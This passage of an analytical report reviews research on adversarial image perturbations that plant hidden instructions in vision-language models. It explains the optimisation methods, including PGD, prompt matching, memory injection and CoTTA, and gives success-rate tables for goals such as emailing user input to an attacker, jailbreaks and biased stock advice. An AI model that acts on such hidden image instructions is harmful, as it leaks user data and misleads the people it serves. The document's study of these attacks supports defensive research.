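Distance also does not predict how vulnerable a model is, because it is calculated without the target model. The same image has the same distance whether the attacker sends it to Mistral, which complied with nearly three quarters of the prompts at 20 pixels, or to GPT-4o, which complied with fewer than a tenth. At best, distance indicates how readable the words are. The correlation also does not show that distance itself matters. Larger type makes text easier to read and reduces the distance, so readability and distance could be correlated even if changing the distance alone had no effect.

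### Restoring the effect of damaged text

Balakrishnan and Mendapara tested this by reducing the distance directly. They started with text that was too small, heavily blurred, rotated by 90° or damaged in several ways at once. They then computed small pixel changes to bring each image closer to its text in four open embedding models, without using the target models. Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels*, a blog post on this second study, gives the largest permitted change as 12.5% of the colour scale, or 32 levels, which is twice the limit Ding and colleagues used.

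The researchers selected 50 prompts that had worked on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as plain text but failed on both as damaged images. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and type of damage | ASR before and after | Change in the number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, heavy blur | 0% to 28% | Empty answers fell from 39 to 14 |
| Claude, rotation by 90° | 0% to 22% | Refusals fell from 27 to 19, empty answers from 13 to 8 |
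| GPT-4o, rotation by 90° | 0% to 16% | Failures to read fell from 12 to 7 |
| GPT-4o, 6-pixel type | 0% to 2% | Failures to read fell from 35 to 10, refusals rose from 10 to 28 |

The last row shows the difference between reading an instruction and obeying it more clearly than a success rate can. The pixel changes let GPT-4o read the text in many more cases, but it then refused most of the requests. With rotated text, Claude refused less often after the changes. Cisco interprets this as the changes weakening Claude's tendency to refuse unsafe requests, separately from any improvement in reading.

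The zeros in the "before" figures are there because the researchers kept only prompts that had failed. Some of those prompts might have succeeded on a second attempt with no pixel changes. Balakrishnan and Mendapara also report no comparison with random changes of the same size, which would show how much of the gain depends on moving the image closer to its text. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 0 to 14 successes out of 50, but the smaller gains are less certain. On Mistral, which already had a high success rate, the changes sometimes made the attack less effective.

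### What "illegible" means

SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* reported that the blurred images became readable to the models without becoming any clearer to people or OCR programs. Balakrishnan and Mendapara did not test whether people or OCR programs could read the images. Amy Chang, who heads Cisco's AI threat research, described the changes to eSecurity Planet as "tiny, imperceptible tweaks", but a shift of 32 can show as grey speckling on a plain white background.

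There is better evidence for the gap between OCR programs and VLMs. On all the video frames in Tang and Shin's test, the OCR programs Tesseract and EasyOCR scored 0.16 and 0.30 for the words they recovered, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tang and Shin's own model, a small VLM trained on such footage, scored 0.73. That training doesn't explain the whole difference, since GPT-6 Astra scored within about 0.01 of a larger version of the model on the full test, which also included photographs. An OCR program's failure to find text is therefore weak evidence that a VLM will not read it.

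A model may still be able to read text that a person cannot. An encoder may place damaged text close to its meaning because traces of the letters remain, as in a blurred video frame. In the Cisco experiment, the pixel changes may also have added information about the wording that the damaged letters no longer carried, because the researchers computed those changes from the text itself. Every image in that experiment began as a picture of text, so it is unclear how much the models still relied on the remains of the letters.

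## How can a pixel pattern without letters act as an instruction?

In the Cisco experiments, pixel changes made damaged text work again. An optimised perturbation can also steer a model when the picture contains no text, for instance by making the model give an answer the attacker chose.

Researchers first made images that forced a model to repeat one fixed sentence, which is not really following an instruction. An instruction such as "answer in Spanish" produces a different reply to each question, and later images work more like a rule of this kind.

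### How a program finds the perturbation

Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, state the usual goal as a formula. Let *x* be the original image, *q* the user's question, and *y* the answer the attacker wants, consisting of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ. The program looks for the change δ that maximises

log P(*y* | *q*, *x* + δ) = Σⱼ log P(*y*ⱼ | *q*, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁, *x* + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

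A language model produces one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which computers handle more reliably. A long answer is likely only if each of its tokens is very likely. When a model samples its output, it produces a given 20-token answer in full only 12% of the time if each token has a probability of 0.9, but 82% of the time if each has a probability of 0.99.

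For each term in the sum, the program gives the model the earlier tokens of the desired answer, even if the model would have written something else. This technique, called teacher forcing, lets the program work on the tenth token before the model gets the first one right.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the program computes the gradient and moves every colour value a small, fixed distance in the direction that makes the answer more likely. It then pulls back any value that has left the budget:

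*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₖ + α · sign(∇ log P(*y* | *q*, *x*ₖ)) )

Here *x*ₖ is the image after *k* steps, ∇ is the gradient, and sign keeps only the plus or minus sign of each gradient value. α is the step size, and Π is the projection that keeps the changes within the budget. With a budget of 16, if a step would take a colour value 17 levels above its original, Π brings it back to 16 above.

The method is powerful because it combines many tiny effects. Suppose that changing one colour value by one level shifts the log-probability of the answer by 0.00001. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If the program moves each value one level in the direction that favours the answer, the shifts add up to about 1.5, which makes the answer about 4.5 times as likely. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because most of the shifts cancel out and the total is typically about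 0.004. These estimates hold only for small changes, so the program recomputes the gradient after every step.

In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that they could not make LLaVA produce exact sentences with PGD. They blame the abrupt corrections at the edge of the budget and the difficulty of optimising a whole sequence of tokens at once. Their own method needs no corrections because it describes each colour value with a smooth function that always stays within the budget, and it uses earlier gradients to steady the search. Other teams have succeeded with PGD on versions of LLaVA, so the failure probably reflects the details of the set-up rather than a general limit.

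### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

PGD works on pixels because their colour values can change by small amounts. A program cannot make the word "cat" 1% more like "dog"; it can only keep the word or replace it. It can compute a gradient for the word's vector, but a small step in that direction usually leads to a point that corresponds to no word. A text attack therefore has to try many replacements, whereas an image attack can adjust all the colour values at once.

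Wang and colleagues also found that random noise in the image changed the model's output probabilities more than replacing words in the prompt with synonyms did. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the output is guaranteed to withstand less change in the image than in the text. Neither result settles much, because the two kinds of change have no common unit. Stronger noise or less exact synonyms could alter the result of the experiment, and the proof compares distances between pixel values with distances between word vectors. A better test is to give an image attack and a text attack the same goal and see which one reaches it.

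### The first demonstrations

In July 2023, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues published *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, a study of two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. They began with two simpler ideas. Writing the instruction into the picture worked on neither model. They also considered altering a picture until its vectors matched those of a written instruction, but found this impractical. The vision encoder and the language model's text embedding come from different models that were not trained to produce similar vectors, a mismatch called the modality gap. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses a whole picture into a single vector of the size the language model uses for one token. Even a perfect match would have replaced the picture's content, so the model could no longer have discussed it.

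The team therefore optimised the perturbation to make the model begin its first answer by saying that it would always follow a certain instruction. Chatbots feed the whole conversation back into the model at each turn, so from the second turn onwards the model received this sentence as ordinary text and acted on it. The pixels only had to make the model produce that one fixed sentence. In the published examples, LLaVA talked like a pirate or kept mentioning cows while still answering questions about the picture.

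The user could see the announcement, so the attack was not stealthy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no limit on the size of the perturbation and did not try to hide it. In some cases, though, it covered only an unimportant part of the image and looked like a processing error. They describe their examples as proofs of concept and report no success rates.

Two months later, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, measured how often such attacks succeed under a fixed budget. They optimised each image on a large collection of user requests, so that it would work whatever the user typed, and tested it on requests they had held back. They tried four goals on a version of LLaVA with 13 billion parameters:

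- **Exact sentence:** reply to every request with the same sentence, which contains a malicious link.
- **Data leak:** copy the user's request into a command that emails it to the attacker.
- **Jailbreak:** comply with harmful requests.
- **False fact:** answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

The table gives the success rates. The last row is for an attack that uses no image and adds 32 optimised tokens of text to each request.

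| Budget ε (of 255) | Exact sentence | Data leak | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| Optimised text | 13.5% | 0% | 82% | not tested |

The exact sentence never appeared at a budget of 2 and appeared 94% of the time at 4. The strict criterion, which rejected any answer with even one wrong character, may partly explain this jump. A modest gain in the probability of each token can greatly raise the probability of the whole sentence, as the calculation with 20 tokens shows. Where the success rate was zero, the program found no working image in up to 12 hours of computation, but a better search might find one.

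The last row supports the claim that pixels are easier to optimise than words, but not for every goal. Text did far worse than images at producing the exact sentence and the data leak, even though the text was allowed to be complete nonsense. Much of the shortfall on the exact sentence arose because most answers included the sentence but then continued past it. On jailbreaks, optimised text did better than the image with a budget of 4. A jailbreak requires less precision because many different answers count as success.

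The data leak is closer to a real instruction than the exact sentence, because the correct output depends on what the user typed. The false fact goes further. Nobody could easily write out thousands of examples of how a model would talk if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, so Bailey and colleagues used a method they call prompt matching. They gave the model a written prompt *p* stating the false fact and recorded its responses to many questions. They then searched for an image that had the same effect without the prompt:

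M(*x* + δ, *q*) ≈ M(*x*₀, *p* + *q*) for every question *q*

Here M gives the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, and *x*₀ is an ordinary image. The method has to compare probabilities because the prompt leaves the wording of most answers unchanged. For example, a prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is doesn't change the answer that the capital of the United States is Washington. But it still shifts the probabilities slightly, and the program can match those shifts.

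The most successful images did more than change one memorised sentence. When asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber. The test had only 20 questions, so the 10% success rate at a perturbation budget of 16 represents two answers. The paper's abstract reports success rates above 80% for all four goals and describes the perturbations as small, but the success rate for the false fact passed 80% only when the perturbation was unlimited.

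Bailey and colleagues also tested patches, which are visible squares of optimised pixels placed on the picture. When they moved the patch to a random position each time, the optimisation produced recognisable objects and text inside it, although the program had no instruction to draw letters. Lettering is apparently one of the patterns that affect a model wherever they appear in the picture.

### The image as a soft prompt

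In their stock chart example, Zhang and colleagues made the model answer sensibly but with the attacker's slant. They use the term "meta-instruction" for this kind of hidden command, which applies to every question about the image.

Their method treats the image as a soft prompt. A written prompt reaches a language model as a sequence of vectors, one per token, each taken from a fixed list, whereas the vectors in a soft prompt can take any value. Developers use soft prompts to adapt a model with less computation, by adjusting only these vectors through gradient descent and leaving the model's weights unchanged. An outsider normally cannot do this, because users submit text, not vectors. But the vectors from a vision encoder need not match any word, and an attacker can adjust them indirectly by changing the pixels, within the limits set by the encoder and the allowed size of the pixel changes.

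For each of 15 photographs, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o write 100 questions and answer them with the desired slant. If fewer than 80% of the answers had the slant, they generated a new set. They used 40 of the pairs to compute the perturbation with PGD and kept the other 60 for testing. Because the training answers were about the picture, the perturbation did not push the attacked model towards irrelevant text. ChatGPT judged about 96% of its answers relevant, compared with none for images made by an earlier jailbreak method that trained on fixed harmful sentences.

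The researchers tested twelve goals, which they call meta-objectives, on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, with a budget of 32. The table covers nine of them. It omits English, formal style and neutral tone because the models nearly always met the first two without an attack and usually met the third. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that met the goal in three conditions: no attack, an explicit written instruction with a clean image, and the altered image alone.

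| Goal | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
| Negative tone | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| French | 0 / 77 / 79 | 0 / 8 / 31 | 0 / 5 / 36 |
| Informal style | 1 / 60 / 18 | 2 / 2 / 36 | 7 / 99 / 21 |
| Republican bias | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
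| Democratic bias | 0 / 15 / 38 | 0 / 37 / 15 | 0 / 10 / 37 |
| Spam | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Link to a website | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

The image did better than the written instruction in 20 of these 27 comparisons. The clearest cases are languages and advertising. LLaVA answered in Spanish 21% of the time with the image and 1% when asked in writing. MiniGPT-4 added the spam message to 51% of its answers with the image and 36% with the written request.

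Some images clearly failed. The one meant to make LLaVA answer negatively did so in 5% of cases, compared with 3% with no attack. The equivalent image for InstructBLIP made negative answers less common. LLaVA also showed both forms of political bias less strongly with the image than with written instructions. On MiniGPT-4, halving the perturbation budget to 16 reduced positive answers from 44% to 26% and negative ones from 33% to 27%.

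The percentages are averages over 15 photographs, so they don't show how much success varied between images. A rate of 20% could mean that every image worked on a fifth of the questions, or that three images worked on all of them and the other twelve on none. The second case would suit an attacker better, since they could test the images in advance and publish only the three that worked.

### Do images unlock suppressed abilities?

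The developers of LLaVA started with Llama 2, a language model that can follow many kinds of instruction, and trained it further on requests about pictures. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training suppressed some of the original abilities without erasing them, and that an image acting as a soft prompt can bring them back, which would explain why an image can work when words don't.

The results for Spanish fit this idea. LLaVA could evidently write Spanish but almost never did when asked. MiniGPT-4 obeyed the written request 79% of the time, and the image raised that by only one percentage point, as one would expect if its training had not suppressed this ability.

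But the comparison gives the image an advantage. The researchers optimised each image for an hour or more to produce exactly the answers they wanted, but for each goal they used only one written instruction, the same one they had given to GPT-4, and did not adapt it to the models under attack. InstructBLIP's results suggest that the written instructions sometimes had the wrong effect. With no instruction, it gave formal answers 94% of the time, but only 13% of the time when told to be formal. When told to be informal, it gave informal answers 99% of the time. Adding either instruction seems to have made its answers less formal.

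The image may also work more simply, by making Spanish words more likely at each step without restoring any general ability to follow instructions. A soft prompt can do that to a model with no suppressed abilities.

Several experiments could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could give the original Llama 2 the same written requests, with a description in place of each picture. If it also failed to answer in Spanish, the later training would not be the cause. They could try hundreds of wordings on LLaVA, including some in Spanish, to see how much of the gap comes from poor wording. They could also retrain LLaVA on a wider range of instructions. If the conjecture is right, this should make written requests more effective and shrink the advantage of images.

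Another test could show whether the advantage depends on using an image. Researchers could leave the picture unchanged, insert a few free vectors among the words of the question, and optimise those. If the vectors worked as well as the altered picture, the advantage would come from soft prompts in general rather than from vision.

### Results on newer open models

The models in these early experiments date from 2023, but more recent work shows that later open models are still vulnerable when the attacker has their weights. Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL with five prompts, ten pictures and ten target sentences, which makes 500 combinations per model. GPT-4o judged the results, and the success rate ranged from 78% to 100%, depending on the model and the prompt. The program optimised each image for a prompt supplied in advance, so these figures don't measure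 how well the attack works with other questions a user might ask. The published rates for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five prompts, which would be a surprising coincidence.

Schlarmann and Hein made images that steer a model's answers only when the conversation reaches a certain topic. A picture usually stays in the model's input for the whole conversation, so it can still affect an answer many turns later. In their scenario, a user uploads a photograph of a landmark, asks where it is, and then talks about other things. When the user asks which stock to buy, the model recommends the one the attacker chose.

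To achieve this, the program maximises the sum of two log-probabilities:

log P(normal answer | first question, *x* + δ) + log P(target answer | conversation so far, trigger question, *x* + δ)

The first term keeps the model's answer to the opening question normal, so that the user notices nothing. The second makes the target answer likely when the user asks the trigger question. During the optimisation, the program varies the length of the conversation, up to eight turns, so that the perturbation does not depend on when the trigger question is asked.

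With a budget of 8, the attack worked on at least some images for all three models tested: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, each with about 8.5 billion parameters. It could still work after more than 25 unrelated turns, and rephrasing the questions lowered its success rate slightly. An attempt counted as a success only if the target message appeared after the trigger and nowhere before it. When the researchers optimised for a single question and answer, as in earlier attacks, the attack almost never met this standard beyond the first turn. One target message was about a car that does not exist, and the models often invented reasons to buy it.

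Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL. Its language model, Qwen3-8B, probably does not fully explain this, because LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 uses the same one and was the most vulnerable of the three in most tests with varied conversation topics. Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 have different vision encoders and training, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these factors.

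Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, tried to make a model answer a different question from the one the user typed. To find where in the model the question begins to affect how the picture is represented, they showed MiniGPT-4 pictures of animals and trained small classifiers to name the animal from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer. Rewording the question without changing its meaning made little difference to the classifiers' accuracy. Asking about a plant instead of an animal lowered it by about 25% at layers 13 to 15, which suggests that the model combines the question and the picture in those layers.

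Their program therefore tries to make the hidden states in these layers match those that the attacker's own question and picture would produce. Part of what it minimises is

Σₗ ‖ Hₗ(*q*, *x* + δ) − Hₗ(*q*\*, *x*\*) ‖²

where Hₗ is the hidden state at layer *l*, and *q*\* and *x*\* are the attacker's question and picture. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had rejected a similar idea because image vectors and text vectors are too different at the point where they enter the language model. Yang and colleagues compare hidden states deeper inside it, where each vector already combines information from both.

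They report a 99.24% success rate when attacking the source model, the same one they had used to compute the perturbation. The budget was nominally 16, but this is an average over the picture, and pixels in the main object could change by more. In their comparison, targeting early, middle or late layers gave 100% success on the source model. The program also optimised the final answer directly in every case, which may be enough on its own when the attacker has the target's weights.

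It is also unclear whether the model answers the attacker's question instead of the user's. For each collection of photographs, the attacker's question and answer were always the same. With everyday scenes, for example, the question was which animal the picture showed, and the answer was a sheep. A model that says "sheep" may have reinterpreted the user's question, or the perturbation may only have made that word very likely. Researchers could test this with pictures of various animals, optimising for the new question without specifying an answer. A model that had switched tasks would then name the animal in each picture.

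## Do hidden instructions work on commercial models whose weights are secret?

The optimised perturbations in the previous section worked best when the attacker had the target model's weights. To attack a commercial model, the attacker has to compute the perturbation on an open model, called a surrogate. If the perturbation also works on the commercial model, it is said to transfer.

Transfer is plausible because different vision encoders learn similar things. Every good encoder has to distinguish dogs from sheep, so a pixel pattern that makes one encoder's vectors more sheep-like may do the same to another's. The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

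### Matching the meaning of a picture

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, describe M-Attack, a method for making a commercial model describe one picture as if it were another. The program looks for the change δ that maximises

(1/*m*) Σⱼ cos( *f*ⱼ(*x* + δ), *f*ⱼ(*x*\*) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original picture, *x*\* is the target picture, and *f*ⱼ is the *j*-th of *m* open image encoders. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The formula doesn't include a question or an answer, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

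Averaging gradients over several encoders helps because it shrinks the parts specific to each encoder. Suppose each encoder's gradient has a useful component of length 1, which all the encoders share, and a private component of length 3 in a random direction. Averaging over nine encoders leaves the shared component at 1 but shrinks the private one to about 3/√9 = 1. Li and colleagues used three versions of CLIP, which probably helps less than three unrelated encoders would, because averaging does not remove peculiarities common to all CLIP models.

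At each step, the program also crops a random part of the altered picture, enlarges it and compares only that part with the target. Without the cropping, the surrogates' vectors for the altered picture and the target were closer together, but fewer attacks succeeded on commercial models. The program had overfitted to details of the surrogates. Cropping makes overfitting harder because many different parts of the picture have to resemble the target.

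Li and colleagues also found that when three earlier methods failed, Gemini 2.0 gave vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 45% to 76% of the failures, and GPT-4o did so in 6% to 21%. The perturbations had evidently affected the models without giving them anything recognisable to describe. M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering.

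### Why an exact sentence is harder

Making a model describe a dog as a sheep is different from giving it an instruction. It is also easier than making the model produce an exact sentence, because many descriptions of a sheep would count as a success. An attacker may also lack a suitable target picture. Ding and colleagues point out that many things an attacker might want a model to say, such as a recommendation to take a particular action, do not correspond to any natural picture.

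One alternative is to alter the picture so that its vector matches the one CLIP's text encoder gives for the sentence. The modality gap makes this unreliable, even though CLIP was trained on pictures and their captions. When Ding and colleagues tested Agent-Attack, a 2024 method of this kind, it produced the desired sentence on GPT-4o in only 3% of attempts.

A better target is a picture of the sentence in white letters on a black background. If an altered photograph has similar vectors to this picture, the commercial model may respond as if it had seen the words. The attack then depends on the model's ability to read. This matters because the surrogates are only encoders and can't show how a commercial language model will respond.

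Even so, it is harder to make a model see a particular sentence than an object. When Ding and colleagues gave M-Attack a picture of a sentence to match, GPT-4o described the altered picture as showing that sentence in 43% of cases and produced the sentence itself in 32%. Both rates are far below the figure of over 90%, though that figure comes from a different experiment. A model may recognise a sheep from a rough resemblance to wool, but it needs more detail than that to identify words.

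### How CoTTA combines lettering with a perturbation

Ding and colleagues published their method, the Covert Triggered dual-Target Attack (CoTTA), in March 2026 and revised the paper in August. The attack first adds faint lettering to the centre of the picture by moving every colour value inside the letters up or down by 16, the maximum allowed. The program adjusts the size and angle of the text during the optimisation. It then adds a perturbation to the whole picture. The combined change must stay within 16, so the perturbation can weaken the letters or change the pixels around them, but it cannot make the letters stronger.

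The program computes the perturbation with three CLIP-type encoders and two targets, the written sentence and a picture of it. For each encoder, it tries to increase the sum

cos( *f*(*x*′), *f*(*G*) ) + cos( *f*(*x*′), *t*(*p*) ) + meanᵢ cos( *f*ᵢ(*x*′), *f*ᵢ(*G*) )

where *x*′ is the altered photograph, *G* the picture of the sentence, *t*(*p*) the text encoder's vector for the sentence, and *f*ᵢ the vector for patch *i*. The last term compares the two pictures patch by patch, which should help with letters because their details are local.

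The target picture also changes during the optimisation. The program moves the picture's vectors closer to those of the sentence and further from those of the altered photograph. Ding and colleagues argue that moving away from the photograph keeps the target informative. Otherwise the program could settle early on a match that works only on the surrogates. For the same reason, it alternates between several paraphrases of the sentence.

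The CoTTA tests covered two tasks, with 100 pictures each. In the captioning task, the user asked for a description, and the attacker wanted the model to give a short recommendation instead, such as to look something up. In the question-answering task, the user asked a multiple-choice science question from the ScienceQA collection, and the attacker wanted the model to answer that none of the options was correct. The table shows the ASR for the target sentence, with captioning before the slash and question answering after it. FOA-Attack (Jia and colleagues, 2025) builds on M-Attack with a more elaborate way of matching features.

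| Model | Agent-Attack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% / 2% | 32% / 49% | 42% / 53% | 74% / 82% |
| GPT-5 | 7% / 0% | 29% / 11% | 22% / 12% | 53% / 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 4% / 2% | 65% / 39% | 69% / 42% | 81% / 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 6% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 7% / 2% |

CoTTA did best in every row, though on Claude the margins are too small to mean much. Jia's and Li's teams designed their methods to match natural pictures. Ding's team adapted those methods by using the picture of the sentence as the target, and the original teams might have adapted them better.

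### What counted as producing the sentence

An output counted as a success if its similarity score was above 0.3. How much this lenient threshold matters depends on the task.

Similarity scores on captioning were low. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.348 with an ASR of 81%, so its successful outputs averaged at most 0.43. Some of them may have been ordinary descriptions that mentioned the hidden sentence, which would show that the model read the text but not that it followed it.

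Scores were much higher on question answering, where GPT-4o averaged 0.820 with an ASR of 82%. The successes must have averaged at least 0.93, even if every failure scored just under the threshold, so in those cases the model did give the attacker's answer. Ding and colleagues also tested two older methods, AttackVLM and AnyAttack, which produced this answer on GPT-4o in at most 1% of cases. A perturbed picture alone therefore does not lead the model to reject all the options.

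In both tasks, though, the hidden text was the output the attacker wanted. The attack could succeed if the model repeated words it found in the picture or treated them as the answer to the question. Neither task required the model to carry out a command whose result differed from the text, such as replying in another language or sending an email. The experiments therefore show that an attacker can use a nearly unchanged picture to put a chosen sentence into a commercial model's answer, but they are weaker evidence that the model will follow hidden instructions in general. This may partly explain why CoTTA did so much worse in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

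With 100 pictures, an ASR of 74% has a standard error of about 4 points. Ding and colleagues repeated the captioning test with 1,000 pictures on three of the models, not including Claude. CoTTA's ASR was 64.7% on GPT-4o (against 41.3% for FOA-Attack), 54.4% on GPT-5 (against 22.8%) and 73.2% on Gemini 2.5 (against 58.4%). CoTTA's advantage over FOA-Attack is therefore real, but the larger test, which gives the better estimates, puts its ASR about 9 points lower on GPT-4o and 8 points lower on Gemini than the smaller test did.

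Promptfoo's *Invisible Visual Prompt Injection*, an entry in the AI-testing company's catalogue of attacks, notes that nobody has documented an independent reproduction of these results. It also notes that the paper does not specify which versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 it tested, though both names cover several models of different sizes.

### Which parts of CoTTA matter

Ding and colleagues removed one component at a time and repeated the captioning test on GPT-4o. Under the looser criterion, the model only had to describe the altered photograph as it would describe the picture of the sentence. Under the stricter one, the output had to resemble the sentence itself.

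| Version | Looser criterion | Stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 81% | 74% |
| Without the written sentence as a target | 75% | 70% |
| With a fixed target picture | 73% | 68% |
| Without the faint lettering | 66% | 54% |
| Without the picture of the sentence as a target | 27% | 22% |

The target picture matters most by far. Without it, the program can only aim for the sentence's text vector, and the success rate falls by 52 points under the stricter criterion. This agrees with the poor results of Agent-Attack, which also relies on text vectors.

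The faint lettering adds 20 points under the stricter criterion, a gain too large to be chance. The other two components add only 4 to 8 points each, which could be noise with 100 pictures. Removing either one slightly raised the average similarity to the target sentence, from 0.339 to about 0.35. The changing target picture, the most complicated part of the method, may contribute little.

The table lacks a version with the lettering alone, for which Ding and colleagues give no success rate.

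### Differences between commercial models

The same altered pictures can work on one company's model and fail on another's. Claude 4.5 resisted every method in both tasks, more likely because the perturbation usually failed to make the hidden sentence legible to it than because Anthropic has trained it to ignore instructions inside images. CoTTA's success rate on Claude was only 8% even under the looser criterion, which counted describing the text as a success. If Claude had usually read the sentence but not followed it, more of its descriptions should have mentioned the text.

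In the earlier results for faint lettering, Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.7 also responded less than some competitors did. Anthropic's encoders may differ more from CLIP than its competitors' do, or its software may process images in a way that removes small changes. Outsiders cannot tell, because the companies publish too little about their vision encoders.

Gemini 2.5 was the easiest model to attack on captioning. Even M-Attack, which uses no lettering, produced the target sentence in 65% of cases on Gemini, compared with 32% on GPT-4o. But on question answering, M-Attack did worse on Gemini than on GPT-4o, so how vulnerable a model is relative to others depends on the task as well as on its encoder.

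GPT-5 was harder to attack than GPT-4o, but how much harder depended on the method. On question answering, FOA-Attack's success rate dropped from 53% on GPT-4o to 12% on GPT-5, while CoTTA's dropped from 82% to 58%. Testing only FOA-Attack could therefore have made GPT-5 seem much more resistant than it was.

### Perturbations that do not transfer

M-Attack and CoTTA compare vectors from image encoders, whereas *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* creates its meta-instructions by optimising the complete model's answers. To test whether these images also transfer, Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations for positive, negative and neutral answers on a 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, then tried them on five other models. Each cell gives the percentage of answers with the desired tone, first for the clean image and then for the altered one.

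| Target model | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, smaller version | 15 / 32 | 12 / 43 | 73 / 86 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | 26 / 44 | 5 / 35 | 69 / 86 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 47 | 3 / 12 | 84 / 59 |
| InstructBLIP | 11 / 31 | 26 / 42 | 63 / 88 |
| GPT-4o | 28 / 23 | 5 / 6 | 67 / 83 |

On the open models, the images usually had the intended effect. On GPT-4o, the image meant to produce positive answers made them slightly less common, and the one meant to produce negative answers changed almost nothing. Only the neutral image appeared to work, and that may be a side effect of the added noise, which could make the model's descriptions more cautious. This would also explain the drop in positive answers.

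The results for the open models are probably somewhat too high. For each perturbation, the researchers tried ten versions saved at different points in the optimisation and reported the most successful one. If each version had a true success rate of 15% on 60 test questions, the best of ten independent versions could reach about 22% by chance. This may also help explain why the transferred image for negative answers succeeded more often (12% on LLaVA and 42% on InstructBLIP) than images the researchers had computed directly on those models (5% and 18%).

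Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran a much larger test on more than 40 open models. They optimised images to make a model comply with harmful requests, then asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how harmful and useful the answers were. The images always worked on the model they were optimised on and had almost no effect on the others. An image optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but did no better on other models.

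They then looked for cases where transfer should be easy. Four models had the same vision encoder, the same language model and the same starting values for the layer connecting them, and differed only in the amount of additional training data. An image computed on one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. When developers had trained the parts of two models in a different order, the image did not transfer at all. Further training also weakened the effect. An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the score of about 30% without an attack.

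These experiments explain much of the success of M-Attack and CoTTA. In the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, images did not transfer between models just because the models shared a vision encoder. The images must therefore have depended on how the rest of the model used the encoder's output, which a small change in training can alter. A perturbation that makes a photograph resemble a picture of a sheep, or a picture of a sentence, depends less on this, because any capable VLM has learned to recognise sheep and read sentences.

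Schaeffer and colleagues achieved strong transfer in most cases with eight models that closely resembled the target, and they do not rule out transferable image jailbreaks. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reported better transfer from a method that rewards answers with the right meaning instead of requiring exact words.

### Transfer within a family of models

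Yang and colleagues also designed their attack to transfer to other models. It targets a model's middle layers to make the model answer a different question. They computed perturbations on four open models and tested them on six, using three collections of photographs. They assume the attacker knows the user's question in advance, which is a much stronger assumption than in CoTTA.

Their main result is an average success rate of 66.36% on models other than the one used for the optimisation. They describe this as a black-box result, but the targets were all open models, none of them commercial. For each target, they also used the source model that gave the best result, which a real attacker could not identify without testing. The average hides a sharp division:

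| Target model | Everyday scenes (COCO) | Single objects (ImageNet) | Pictures containing text (TextVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 96% | 93% | 81% |
| InstructBLIP | 91% | 94% | 82% |
| BLIVA | 91% | 94% | 88% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna | 90% | 70% | 52% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | 28% | 27% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13% | 29% | 21% |

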